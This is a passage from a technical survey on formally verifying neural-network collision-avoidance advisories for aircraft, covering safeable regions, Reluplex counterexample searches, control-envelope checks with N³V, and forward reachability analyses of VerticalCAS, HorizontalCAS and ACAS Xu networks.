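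The ownship accelerates at $a_{lo} + c$ instead of $a_{lo}$, where $c$ is the intruder's maximum acceleration. Even if the intruder accelerates at $c$ in the same direction, the ownship still accelerates at $a_{lo}$ relative to it, so the old safe region applies unchanged. In the example, an extra 1 ft/s² restores the gap to 111 ft. The ownship must be capable of this acceleration, so with $a_{lo} = g/4$ and a limit of $g/2$, the proof covers intruders that accelerate at up to $g/4$. The safeable version must also limit how far the ownship can overshoot, which requires an upper limit above $a_{lo} + 2c$. With the same numbers, the intruder's acceleration must stay below $g/8$.

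This protection requires more of the pilot than ACAS X does. The 2015 theorem covers every pilot who follows the advisory, while the game theorem guarantees only that some way of flying avoids a collision. The target climb rate is also relative to the intruder, so the ownship may have to keep accelerating after it reaches the advised rate. A pilot who reaches 1,500 ft/min and holds it has obeyed ACAS X, but could still collide with an intruder that keeps accelerating.

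A separate model lets the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum, as long as it does not turn back. Its safe region must work for every speed in that range, much like the worst case for VerticalCAS. Cleaveland and colleagues have not combined this model with safeable regions, and doing so is hard, probably because the existing proofs are already long. The proof for the simplest model took 163 steps, which the prover checked in 18 seconds, while the proof for the safeable model with a vertically manoeuvring intruder took 2,782 steps and 23 minutes to check.

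## Checking the network's advisories against the safe regions

The regions in which an advisory is safe have curved borders, but most verifiers accept only straight ones. In 2019, Julian and colleagues approximated the curves with straight lines, choosing the lines so that any error would be on the side of caution. They then searched the nine larger VerticalCAS networks for states in which a network issues an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists.

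### Turning a curved region into solver queries

The search region for an advisory contains the states in which that advisory is unsafeable and at least one other is safeable. It leaves out states in which every advisory is unsafeable, because no network could do better there. The researchers prepared each region in four steps:

1. They divided the ownship's vertical rate, from −100 to 100 ft/s, into 100 ranges of 2 ft/s, and drew one region for each range.
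2. They replaced the curved borders with line segments.
3. They cut the result into slices. Each slice has two limits on $\tau$, one straight line below the intruder's altitude and one above it.
4. For each slice, they asked Reluplex whether any input gives the advisory the highest score.

The first step is necessary because the border depends on the ownship's starting vertical rate. Suppose the ownship is told to climb at 1,500 ft/min. If it starts at 0 ft/s, it ends up 39 ft lower than if it had reached the target rate immediately, and if it starts at 2 ft/s, it ends up 33 ft lower. The region for starting rates from 0 to 2 ft/s must use 39 ft throughout, so a state can be up to 6 ft on the safe side of the border for its actual starting rate and still raise an alarm.

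The direction of rounding matters in the second step too. The path of an aircraft accelerating upward is a parabola that bends upward, and a climb is unsafe if the intruder is above a copy of that path shifted down by 100 ft. A straight line between two points on this boundary runs above it and would leave out part of the unsafe region, so the cautious choice is a tangent, which runs below the curve and slightly enlarges the region. If the unsafe region lies below such a curve, the line between two points is the cautious choice.

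VerticalCAS reuses the advisory for $\tau = 6$ during the last six seconds, so Julian and colleagues adjusted the slices from that period. The networks also take the intruder's vertical rate as an input, but Julian and colleagues do not state which range the queries allowed for it.

### What the search found

The procedure produced 42,032 queries, which Reluplex answered in 11 hours on nine threads. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them, or 9.4% (the paper prints 9.14%).

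| Unsafeable advisory issued by the network | Counterexamples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 2,605 | 66% |
| Do not climb, do not descend | 91 | 2% |
| Climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min | 340 | 9% |
| Strengthen to 1,500 ft/min | 510 | 13% |
| Strengthen to 2,500 ft/min | 411 | 10% |

The share of failed queries is a poor measure of how often the networks are wrong. Reluplex stops at the first counterexample in a slice, so the total is the number of slices that contain one, and it grows when the slices get smaller. For the network used after "clear of conflict", the main search found 456 counterexamples, while a second search with finer slices found 1,476. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (Mell, Brown and colleagues, 2020) gives a better measure, the share of states in which a network issues an unsafeable advisory. Its networks had the same shape and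 were trained on the same kind of table. The share was 0.22% for the network used after "clear of conflict" and 0.20% for the one used after "climb at least 1,500 ft/min".

The second search tested whether the straight lines had caused false alarms. It used segments of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, rounding the region outward in one set of runs and inward in the other. All ten settings gave 1,476 counterexamples. This is plausible because even a two-second segment deviates only about 5 ft from the curve of an aircraft accelerating at $g/3$. Julian and colleagues add that most counterexamples lie near parts of the border that are already straight. The straight lines therefore caused no false alarms, although the rounding over vertical rates could still have caused some.

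Most of the failures are "clear of conflict" advisories. In one example, with little time and altitude separation left, the network still advises no manoeuvre across much of the region where that advice is unsafeable. For the network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the counterexamples cluster around $\tau = 7$ seconds, just before VerticalCAS stops updating $\tau$.

Some of these faults may come from the table. The optimisation penalises every alert, and the researchers suggest changing the policy as well as the network. They did not run the same search on the table, so the result does not show whether the network is less safe than the table. To compare them, a test would have to include only the states in which the table's advisory is safeable. Since the table's advisory changes from one grid cell to the next, the slices would also have to follow the borders of those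 cells.

### Where the climb and descend regions meet

Many counterexamples lie on the border between two advisories, and some of them are due to a defect in the criterion. Consider again the level ownship and level intruder, with a one-second step and a strongest advisory of 2,500 ft/min. These are the intruder heights, close to the ownship's altitude, for which each advisory is safeable:

| Horizontal separation lost in | Climb is safeable | Descend is safeable | Where the network may switch |
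|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Below +18 ft | Above −18 ft | Anywhere in a 36 ft band |
| About 4.6 s | Below 0 ft | Above 0 ft | Only at 0 ft |
| 4 s | Below −24 ft | Above +24 ft | Neither works in between, so the search skips that band |

At about 4.6 seconds, the two unsafeable regions touch at a single point, and no other advisory is safeable near that point. To pass the test, the network must switch from "climb" to "descend" at exactly that altitude. A trained network will switch slightly too high or too low, and a complete verifier will find the error, however small.

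The violation can be trivial. Suppose the network switches 1 ft too high, and the intruder is half a foot above the ownship. The network advises a climb, and a pilot who only just complies is 99.5 ft above the intruder when horizontal separation is lost. This counts as an NMAC for about a hundredth of a second, until the pilot has climbed another half foot. Julian and colleagues concluded that no network can meet such a requirement in all situations.

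They proposed a relaxed criterion, *safeable2*, which covers only states with at least two safeable advisories. This gives the network a strip of states in which to switch advisories, and it excludes the states with only one safeable advisory, where many counterexamples lie. The guarantee is weaker, because a safeable advisory ensures that one good follow-up exists, but not two. An encounter could therefore pass from a checked state into an unchecked one, where the step-by-step argument that rules out NMACs would end.

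Nobody seems to have developed safeable2 further. Later in 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer instead followed whole encounters forward in time, using smaller networks, and did not mention safeable2. Their approach avoids the problem because the meeting point matters only if an encounter can reach it. An ownship that starts climbing at 1,500 ft/min ten seconds before the conflict is nearly 100 ft above a level intruder when 4.6 seconds remain, so the network no longer has to choose between climbing and descending.

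Another solution is to let the scores jump. Mell and colleagues built the safeable condition into the structure of their networks, which reduced the violations to zero. They guarantee that the scores vary continuously except where two constrained regions touch only at their borders, as they do at the meeting point. Because the scores can jump there, these networks can switch at the required altitude, which an ordinary ReLU network can do only by luck.

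### Using a proved control envelope as the specification

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derived the condition on the network from a safety proof. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists all the actions allowed in each state. It requires an existing proof that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe.

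A deliberately simple car from a later paper by the same group shows the idea. The car is at position $p$ and must keep $p > 0$. Its controller picks a velocity $v$ at least every $T$ seconds. The envelope allows any velocity with $p + Tv > 0$, since the car then cannot reach zero before the next decision. The proof uses the invariant $p > 0$, which holds at the start and after every cycle. A network $N$ that picks the velocity is safe if

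$$\text{for every } p > 0: \quad p + T\,N(p) > 0$$

If the network computes $N(p) = -p/2$, it passes with $T = 1$, because $p - p/2$ is positive. With $T = 2$, the left side is zero, so the network fails.

The general recipe is the same. Let $I(s)$ be the invariant and $C(s,a)$ a formula that is true only if the envelope allows action $a$ in state $s$. An existing technique called ModelPlex derives $C$ from the envelope, with a proof that the translation is correct. The verifier then looks for a state that satisfies

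$$I(s) \quad\text{and not}\quad C(s, N(s))$$

If the network picks an allowed action in every state inside the invariant, it can replace the envelope and the safety theorem still holds. The encounter starts inside the invariant, and the original proof shows that after an allowed action, the next cycle also ends inside it. To make this argument rigorous, Teuber and colleagues define a program in differential dynamic logic that behaves exactly like the network and prove the theorem for that program.

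The query concerns a single run of the network, but if the check succeeds, the result holds for the closed loop for unlimited time. A successful check also shows that the network gives a permitted follow-up advisory in every state of the invariant. The safeable argument never proved that such an advisory always exists.

Tools that track the closed loop over time can do so only up to a time limit. Teuber and colleagues compared their tool N³V with four such tools on a network that keeps one car behind another. Only one of the four proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states. N³V took 124 seconds to prove that a retrained version of the network is safe for unlimited time, except in a small region where the cars almost touch and a backup controller would have to brake.

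The check can also reveal faults that testing misses. The team trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind, and it completed 30,000 test steps without a crash. N³V found unsafe actions in large parts of the input range. These actions lead to a crash only under particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

The method requires a known envelope and invariant. For climb and descend advisories, Jeannin and colleagues had already found both. Their first theorem allows a new advisory only if the intruder is in that advisory's safe region, and its invariant is that the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory. Under this stricter standard, an advisory must avoid an NMAC even if the system never changes it.

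### How Mosaic handles curved constraints

The formula for the aircraft contains up to 112 different comparisons, many of them curved, nested in layers of "and" and "or". Standard verifiers accept neither the curves nor the nesting. Mosaic, the algorithm inside N³V, prepares the query for such a verifier and then checks the verifier's alarms exactly:

1. It adds straight-line approximations next to each curved constraint and keeps the original.
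2. It cuts the input space into tiles that do not overlap. Each tile has its own list of forbidden outputs.
3. It passes each tile to an ordinary verifier, without the curved constraints, and collects every region that raises an alarm.
4. In each of these regions, it checks the original curved constraints exactly.

The last step is feasible because each ReLU stays either on or off throughout an alarm region. The network is therefore a single linear formula in that region, and the exact solver has to handle only the network's few inputs, however large the network is.

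For example, a network might have one input $x$ between 0 and 2 and output $y = \max(0, x - 0.5)$, with the property $y \le x^2$ to verify. The tangent to $x^2$ at $x = 1$ gives $x^2 \ge 2x - 1$, so the verifier looks for inputs with $y > 2x - 1$ and finds them exactly where $x < 0.5$. The ReLU is off there, so $y = 0$ and a real violation would need $0 > x^2$. Since that is impossible, the alarm is false and the property holds.

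If the output is instead $y = \max(0, x - 0.2)$, the alarm region in which the ReLU is on runs from $x = 0.2$ to $x = 0.8$. The exact check tests whether $x - 0.2 > x^2$ anywhere in that region. The inequality holds at $x = 0.5$, where the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.25, so the violation is real.

The straight lines only enlarge the forbidden set, so the verifier cannot miss a real counterexample. The exact check removes false counterexamples, and a ReLU network has only finitely many regions to check. Mosaic is therefore sound and complete, provided the programs it uses calculate exactly.

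The tiles in the second step keep the number of queries manageable. A simpler method would expand the formula into every combination of constraints that its logic allows. For the network used after "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min", that could produce 39 trillion combinations, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

### Results for a level intruder

Teuber and colleagues applied N³V to VerticalCAS networks of the same design as those Julian and colleagues had searched. The N³V analysis covered all altitude differences up to 8,000 ft, all vertical rates of the ownship up to 100 ft/s, and $\tau$ from 6 to 40 seconds, with an intruder in level flight.

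| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 58 min |
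| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 32 min |

For the six unsafe networks, the listed regions contain every state in the range where the network breaks the rule, whereas Reluplex had returned only one point per slice. As with the slices, the number of regions does not measure how much of the state space is unsafe, because the regions differ in size.

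In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min. The network instead advises a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows six seconds later. Continuing the climb would have avoided the NMAC, because the search considers only states in which the previous advisory is still safe.

The exact check was necessary for the network used after "do not climb". The straight-line approximation alone raised false alarms, so an approach like the one from 2019 could not have proved this network safe.

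The two positive results appear to conflict with the earlier search. Leaving aside "clear of conflict", Julian and colleagues found 117 counterexamples in the network used after "do not climb" and 200 in the one used after "do not descend". However, the 2024 check considers only states in which the previous advisory is still safe, while the 2019 search also includes states in which the system has to abandon it. The intruder's vertical rate may also explain some of the difference. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks when they checked intruders that climb or descend. Those counterexamples assume that an advised rate is relative to the intruder's, as in the original safety proof, whereas a pilot would read it as an absolute rate.

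### What leaving out "clear of conflict" does to the claim

Teuber and colleagues ignored "clear of conflict" advisories, as Jeannin and colleagues had done, because the original theorem has no safe region for them. This omission considerably weakens the two positive results.

A network can pass the check even if its advisory just before a collision is that no manoeuvre is needed. Errors of this kind were the most common in 2019, making up 438 of the 555 counterexamples in the network used after a "do not climb" advisory and 249 of the 449 in the one used after "do not descend".

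The table also has no row for the network used after "clear of conflict". Encounters normally begin with this network because the system has not yet issued an alert. No result therefore covers its choice of the first manoeuvre.

Even without these omissions, two safe networks would not make the system safe. VerticalCAS switches networks whenever the advisory changes. If the network used after "do not climb" outputs an advisory to descend at 1,500 ft/min, the next advisory comes from the network with 49,428 counterexample regions. The unlimited-time theorem applies only if every network that the system can switch to passes, and six of the eight failed.

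The result for the two networks therefore covers only single advisories. Suppose the intruder flies level, at least six seconds remain and the previous advisory is still safe. If the network then issues any advisory other than "clear of conflict", a pilot who follows it throughout will avoid an NMAC. This does not prove that whole encounters are free of collisions, but it holds for every state in the range and does not depend on the table.

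To include "clear of conflict" in the check, the envelope would need a rule for it. The safeable model of Jeannin and colleagues has one, and using it would also stop mild advisories from being counted as errors when the system can still correct them. However, it brings back the problem at the meeting point, where a network fails unless it switches at exactly the right altitude.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

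Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) have since applied the envelope method to cars in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They proved an envelope for a car that follows another on a single lane, allowing the reaction time and braking force to vary within limits. They then checked a trained network with the same tool in 3.6 hours. The network was unsafe, with counterexamples that included 538 crashes in the default simulation, and an improved version also failed.

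In the same study, the guarantees did not apply to networks trained in the simulator's default setup, because "brake" had a different meaning there. The specification's three actions were to brake, keep speed or accelerate, but the simulator's "brake" only lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to train a new network with direct control of acceleration. An aircraft proof similarly depends on what the pilot or autopilot does after each advisory. The envelope can also serve as a monitor that checks each action during operation, which doesn't require the network to pass verification in advance.

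*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) searches for an invariant that fits a given AI controller, so it doesn't need an existing one. It works on a model with rounded states and discrete time steps, so a strict guarantee needs a margin around the invariant to cover movement between steps. The paper drops this margin when the steps are short enough and justifies this empirically. Applying that argument to collision advisories would need a bound on how far the two aircraft can move between steps.

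Work on VerticalCAS itself is still restricted to level intruders. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) sets the intruder's vertical rate to zero, following earlier studies in which only the ownship manoeuvres.

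## Following encounters forward in time

The envelope check covers whole encounters only if every network passes it, and six of the eight VerticalCAS networks failed. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer used a different method, *forward reachability* analysis. They started from every way an encounter can begin, worked out second by second which states it can reach, and checked that none of those states is an NMAC. A network can pass this analysis even if it gives a dangerous advisory in some state, as long as no encounter reaches that state.

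### Cells, advisories and steps

The state space is continuous, so the analysis divides it into small boxes called *cells*. Before any aircraft moves, a verifier takes each cell and each network and determines which advisories the network can issue anywhere in the cell. The rest is bookkeeping:

1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could reach one second later, under every acceleration the model allows.
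3. Mark every cell that this region touches. These cells form the set for the next second.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set contains an NMAC cell or stops changing.

The analysis also has to remember the previous advisory for each marked cell, because that advisory determines which network runs next.

In VerticalCAS, encounters begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. An intruder can also come into range from far above or below with less time left, so Julian and Kochenderfer add the cells with the largest altitude differences at every step.

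The list of possible advisories in a cell does not depend on how the aircraft fly, so researchers can assume a different pilot response or a harder-turning intruder without running the verifier again.

### Why a set that stops changing proves safety for good

Reaching $\tau = 0$ without an NMAC is not enough, because the aircraft may never regain horizontal separation and would then have to stay vertically apart indefinitely.

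Let $R_t$ be the set of marked cells at time $t$, and let $F$ stand for one pass through steps 2 and 3, so that $R_{t+1} = F(R_t)$. Once $\tau$ has reached zero it stays there, so $F$ is the same at every later second. If the set does not change between two of those seconds, then

$$R_{t+1} = F(R_t) = F(R_{t-1}) = R_t$$

and the same argument applies to every second after that. If $R_t$ contains no NMAC cell, no later set does either.

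The set might instead cycle through several versions. That would also be a proof if none of the versions contains an NMAC cell. A finite grid has finitely many sets of cells, so the sequence must eventually repeat, but this could take too long to be useful. In the collision-avoidance experiments, the sequence always settled on one set.

### One VerticalCAS step by hand

Take a cell in which the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship lies between $h_{min}$ and $h_{max}$, and the ownship's vertical rate between $v_{min}$ and $v_{max}$. The intruder flies level, and the advisory limits the ownship's acceleration to between $a_{min}$ and $a_{max}$. One second later, the new values $h'$ and $v'$ satisfy

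$$h_{min} - v_{max} - \tfrac{1}{2}a_{max} \;\le\; h' \;\le\; h_{max} - v_{min} - \tfrac{1}{2}a_{min}$$

$$v_{min} + a_{min} \;\le\; v' \;\le\; v_{max} + a_{max}$$

$$2h_{min} - v_{max} \;\le\; 2h' + v' \;\le\; 2h_{max} - v_{min}$$

The third line works because the acceleration cancels, so $2h' + v' = 2h - v$ whatever the pilot does. It links the altitude and the vertical rate, which a harder acceleration changes together.

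Suppose the intruder is 100 to 110 ft above an ownship climbing at 2 to 4 ft/s. The only possible advisory is "descend at least 1,500 ft/min", and the acceleration lies between −13.2 and −11.2 ft/s². After one second:

- $h'$ lies between $100 - 4 + 5.6 = 101.6$ ft and $110 - 2 + 6.6 = 114.6$ ft.
- $v'$ lies between $2 - 13.2 = -11.2$ ft/s and $4 - 11.2 = -7.2$ ft/s.
- $2h' + v'$ lies between 196 and 218.

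The third condition excludes two corners of the box. For example, the sum is 192 at $h' = 101.6$ and $v' = -11.2$. No pilot can reach that state, because it would combine the hardest acceleration with the smallest gain in separation.

If every cell is 10 ft high and 2 ft/s wide, the region touches six cells, which cover altitude differences from 100 to 120 ft and vertical rates from −12 to −6 ft/s. The next step starts from all six, including states that the aircraft could not have reached. After another second of the same advisory, the real altitude difference lies between 114.4 and 132.4 ft, but the marked cells run from 110 to 140 ft.

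### How much pilots may vary

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 380 altitude ranges between −3,000 and 3,000 ft, 43 ranges of ownship vertical rate between −2,500 and 2,500 ft/min, and 40 one-second ranges of $\tau$, which makes 653,600 cells. The altitude ranges are narrower where the aircraft are close. Checking nine advisories in nine networks takes 52.9 million queries (the paper gives 52.5 million), and ReluVal took 5.54 CPU-hours to run them.

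This is about 0.4 milliseconds per query. The 2019 search of the safe regions with Reluplex took about 8 seconds of processor time per query, but its networks had more than twice as many ReLUs and its slices were much larger. Within a tiny cell, most ReLUs are probably either always on or always off, so little splitting is needed.

In the pilot model, the ownship accelerates upward at $12.2 \pm \delta$ ft/s² under a first climb advisory and at $13.4 \pm \delta$ ft/s² under a strengthened one, where $\delta$ is a tolerance. Under "clear of conflict", it may accelerate up or down by as much as $3 + \delta$ ft/s². Descent advisories use the same values as climb advisories, in the opposite direction.

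| $\delta$ (ft/s²) | Least vertical separation at $\tau = 0$ (ft) | Least separation in the final set (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | Yes |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | Yes |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | – | No |

With $\delta = 0$, the set stops changing 29 seconds after $\tau$ reaches zero. The separation in the final set is larger because the ownship keeps climbing or descending away from the intruder.

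The proof still holds at $\delta = 5$, but with a margin of one foot. At $\delta = 6$, the marked cells include NMACs, which may be false alarms.

At $\delta = 4$, the proof covers every acceleration that the table's designers assumed after a climb or descend advisory, but not all of their other assumptions. They allowed a pilot who is clear of conflict to accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s², while the proof covers only up to 8 ft/s². They also allowed the intruder to accelerate at up to $g/8$, or about 4 ft/s², while the proof assumes it flies level.

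### Pilots who respond late

A pilot may take a few seconds to react and meanwhile follow an older advisory. To model a three-second delay, Julian and Kochenderfer stored the last three advisories with each marked cell and let the pilot follow any of them. With nine advisories, a cell can have up to 729 such histories.

Even with $\delta = 0$, many NMACs became reachable. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent. The pilot is still carrying out an earlier climb and passes through the intruder's altitude. The ownship is now higher, so the network switches to a climb, just as the pilot begins the descent. The pilot can keep lagging behind the advisories in this way until the aircraft meet.

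The remedy was a rule that allows only one reversal. If the network would reverse its advisory a second time, the system repeats the previous advisory. With this rule, the analysis found no reachable NMAC. ACAS X would implement the rule as an online cost, so the proof applies to ACAS X only if that cost is always large enough to block the second reversal. The result also covers only pilots who respond late but otherwise follow the advisory exactly, because the experiment did not combine the delay with a larger $\delta$.

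### Turn advisories

HorizontalCAS needs far more cells because its state includes the intruder's two-dimensional position and heading. With 360 one-degree headings, the grid has 74.1 million cells. The 40 networks required 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours.

The ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. With $\delta = 0$, the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the assumed rate. In this case, the analysis proves that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart horizontally, and the set stops changing 115 seconds after $\tau$ reaches zero. The assumed rate for a strong turn is 3.5 degrees per second, although the table's model centres strong turns on 3. If this is not a misprint, the proof covers a pilot who turns harder than the table's model assumes.

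A slight increase in $\delta$ made NMACs reachable. In response, Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerting, recomputed the table's scores and trained new networks, which alert in a larger area around the intruder. The new networks passed with $\delta = 0.2$ degrees per second. They also alert more often, though the paper gives no figure for the increase.

A tolerance of 0.2 is still small compared with the turn rates in the table's model, which lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second and an ownship that is clear of conflict turn at up to 1.5. The repair also differs from better training, because the new networks imitate a more cautious table than the original.

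Three further experiments explored the limits of the turn proof:

- **Equal speeds.** When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the proof failed. If a computed region overlaps a nearer cell by even an inch, the analysis marks the whole cell, and the next step starts from there. The intruder can therefore creep closer by up to a cell per second without flying any faster. A slower intruder falls behind, which offsets this effect. If the intruder really is as fast and agile as the ownship, it can chase the ownship into an NMAC, and no better grid would help.
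- **Sensor error.** To model position errors of 5% of the distance, the researchers enlarged each cell before asking which advisories were possible. At 10,000 ft, this adds 500 ft on every side. ReluVal took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn after every previous advisory. The network could then alternate between the two until the aircraft met. The researchers suggest penalising reversals more heavily or limiting them by rule, as they did for late pilots.
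- **A late start.** With several intruders, the system may have to ignore one for a while. The proof still worked when the system first reacted to an intruder 11,600 ft dead ahead, but not at 10,000 ft. At the closing speed of 385 ft/s, that is the difference between 30 and 26 seconds' notice.

The sensor model is harsher than most real sensors because it lets the error change from one extreme to the other every second. Real errors usually persist longer, but using that persistence in a proof would require a bound on how fast the errors can change.

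### How the error grows

Each step adds error in three ways. The analysis treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible throughout the cell. It then replaces the true set of next states with a simpler shape and rounds that shape outward to whole cells. The next step starts from this enlarged set, so the errors compound.

Turning makes this worse. The intruder's coordinates in HorizontalCAS are relative to the ownship's heading, so the axes rotate whenever the ownship turns. Suppose the possible intruder positions fill a square aligned with the axes, and the ownship turns at 3 degrees per second. After one second the square is tilted, and an upright square that contains it must be wider by a factor of

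$$\cos 3^\circ + \sin 3^\circ \approx 1.051$$

After 30 seconds the ownship has turned 90 degrees, and the enclosing square is $1.051^{30} \approx 4.4$ times as wide as the original, though the true set has only rotated. Researchers call this growth of the enclosure the *wrapping effect*.

Smaller cells reduce all three errors but require much more computation. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues showed this trade-off with 50 networks trained on an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. Their analysis was inconclusive with a grid of 6.86 million cells. With 34.6 million cells, it proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 ft apart when the ownship flies at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s.

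They ran the same analysis on the table, using the advisory at the nearest grid point. This makes theirs one of the few closed-loop comparisons of a network with the table it replaces. The figures are the horizontal separations, in feet, that the analysis could guarantee:

| Turn tolerance $\delta$ (degrees/s) | Network, all encounters | Table, all encounters | Network, starting at the same altitude | Table, starting at the same altitude |
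|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 993 | 541 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922 | 485 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 | 460 |

An NMAC requires a separation of less than 500 ft, so the analysis proved the network safe in every setting where it proved the table safe, and in three more. Each figure is only a lower limit on the true separation, so the results don't show that the table lets aircraft come closer than the network does. The last two columns of results cover intruders that start far away at the ownship's altitude. In the other encounters, an intruder can start directly overhead and then descend.

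These networks were not close copies of the table, since they issued its advisory in 94.4% of the states. Irfan and colleagues also sampled boxes in which the table's advisory does not change, and measured how much of each box the network matches. The median across the networks was 99.66%, but the figure for one network was only 67%. The closed-loop proof still held, which supports the earlier point that disagreement with the table is a poor guide to collisions.

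### Sets that keep track of dependence

Other tools avoid the grid and carry a more flexible shape through the encounter. One such shape is a *star set*, which has a centre $c$, a list of direction vectors $v_i$, and linear limits on how far the set extends along them:

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}$$

A tool rotates a star set by rotating $c$ and the vectors $v_i$ and leaving the limits on $\alpha$ unchanged. The result is exact, so the square in the example would still be its original size after 30 seconds.

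Star sets also suit ReLU networks. Once each ReLU in a layer is fixed as on or off, the layer is linear, and each on/off condition is another limit on $\alpha$. The scores are then formulas in the same $\alpha$ as the aircraft's position. The condition that climbing scores best is also a limit on $\alpha$, so the tool can apply the climb to exactly the states in which the network advises it, whereas the cell method has to apply it to the whole cell.

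Two other shapes handle the curved paths of turning aircraft. A *polynomial zonotope* lets each coefficient vary between fixed limits and allows products and powers of the coefficients, which gives the set curved edges. A *Taylor model* is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that covers what the polynomial leaves out. For example, an aircraft at 200 ft/s with a heading error $\theta$ of up to 0.1 radians moves $200\sin\theta$ ft sideways in one second. The Taylor model of this distance is $200\,\theta$, plus or minus 0.034 ft. It keeps the link between heading and position, which a plain range of ±20 ft would lose.

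The choice of method makes a large difference even in a single run of the network. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, bounded the scores of the ACAS Xu networks over the whole input region of property 1. These are the average widths of the range for the "clear of conflict" score:

| Method | Average width | Computing time |
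|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints (their own) | 93 | Over 4 minutes per bound |
| NNV, with star sets | 332 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN, with linear bounds | 373 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA, with zonotopes | 5,242 | 0.16 s per network |

In a closed loop, wide score ranges make more advisories look possible, and the analysis has to follow each one. But the region of property 1 is very large, and the differences should be smaller for the small sets that closed-loop tools use.

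### Ten encounters with the ACAS Xu networks

The 45 ACAS Xu networks are larger than those in the cell-based proofs and take both aircraft's speeds as inputs. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (earlier version presented in 2021), Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues studied the five networks for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. They defined ten encounters, including a head-on approach, two tail chases and intruders closing from either side. The system issues an advisory every two seconds, and the intruder flies straight.

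The number of sets can grow very quickly, because each set may allow several advisories and each advisory leads to a different path. Suppose two advisories are possible at every step. If the tool combines every set with every advisory, it has 781,250 sets after ten steps. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reduced this to 512 by recording which advisory belongs to which set.

Two tools, NNV and nnenum, found all ten encounters free of NMACs. NNV took 39 hours per encounter on average, and nnenum took under three minutes. Much of the difference in time comes from how the tools model flight. NNV encloses the nonlinear flight equations, while nnenum simulates the aircraft and fits a linear approximation within each set. The researchers give no error bound for that approximation, so nnenum's results are weaker as proofs.

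The two tools also gave different results. In the head-on encounter, NNV showed that the network might advise a weak right turn at a step where nnenum showed only "clear of conflict". The team also ran 1,000 random simulations of each encounter and compared the ownship's sideways position in the two tools. The average gap reached 271 ft in the head-on encounter and about 1,100 ft in one of the tail chases. Tiny numerical differences can switch the network from one advisory to another, after which the paths diverge. The aircraft stayed far apart in both tools, but in a tighter encounter such a difference could change whether the encounter is judged safe.

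In each encounter, the ownship can start anywhere in a rectangle 10,000 ft by 400 ft, but both speeds and both headings each have a single fixed value. The ten results therefore do not conflict with the collisions that Bak and Tran found in 2022 with networks from the same set. Bak and Tran searched backward from collisions instead of forward from chosen encounters. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also report that an earlier study by Clavière and co-authors, which used ReluVal's intervals, could verify only 75% of the area when the intruder approached from the side.

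### VerticalCAS in the 2026 competition

Developers of closed-loop tools compare them every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. It complements VNN-COMP, which tests networks in isolation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for systems with neural-network controllers. Four tools took part, and one of the 12 benchmarks was VerticalCAS, which has nine networks, each with five layers of 20 units.

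In that benchmark, the intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below the ownship and flies level, with 25 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The ownship is initially descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s, and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The ownship must stay more than 100 ft above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds.

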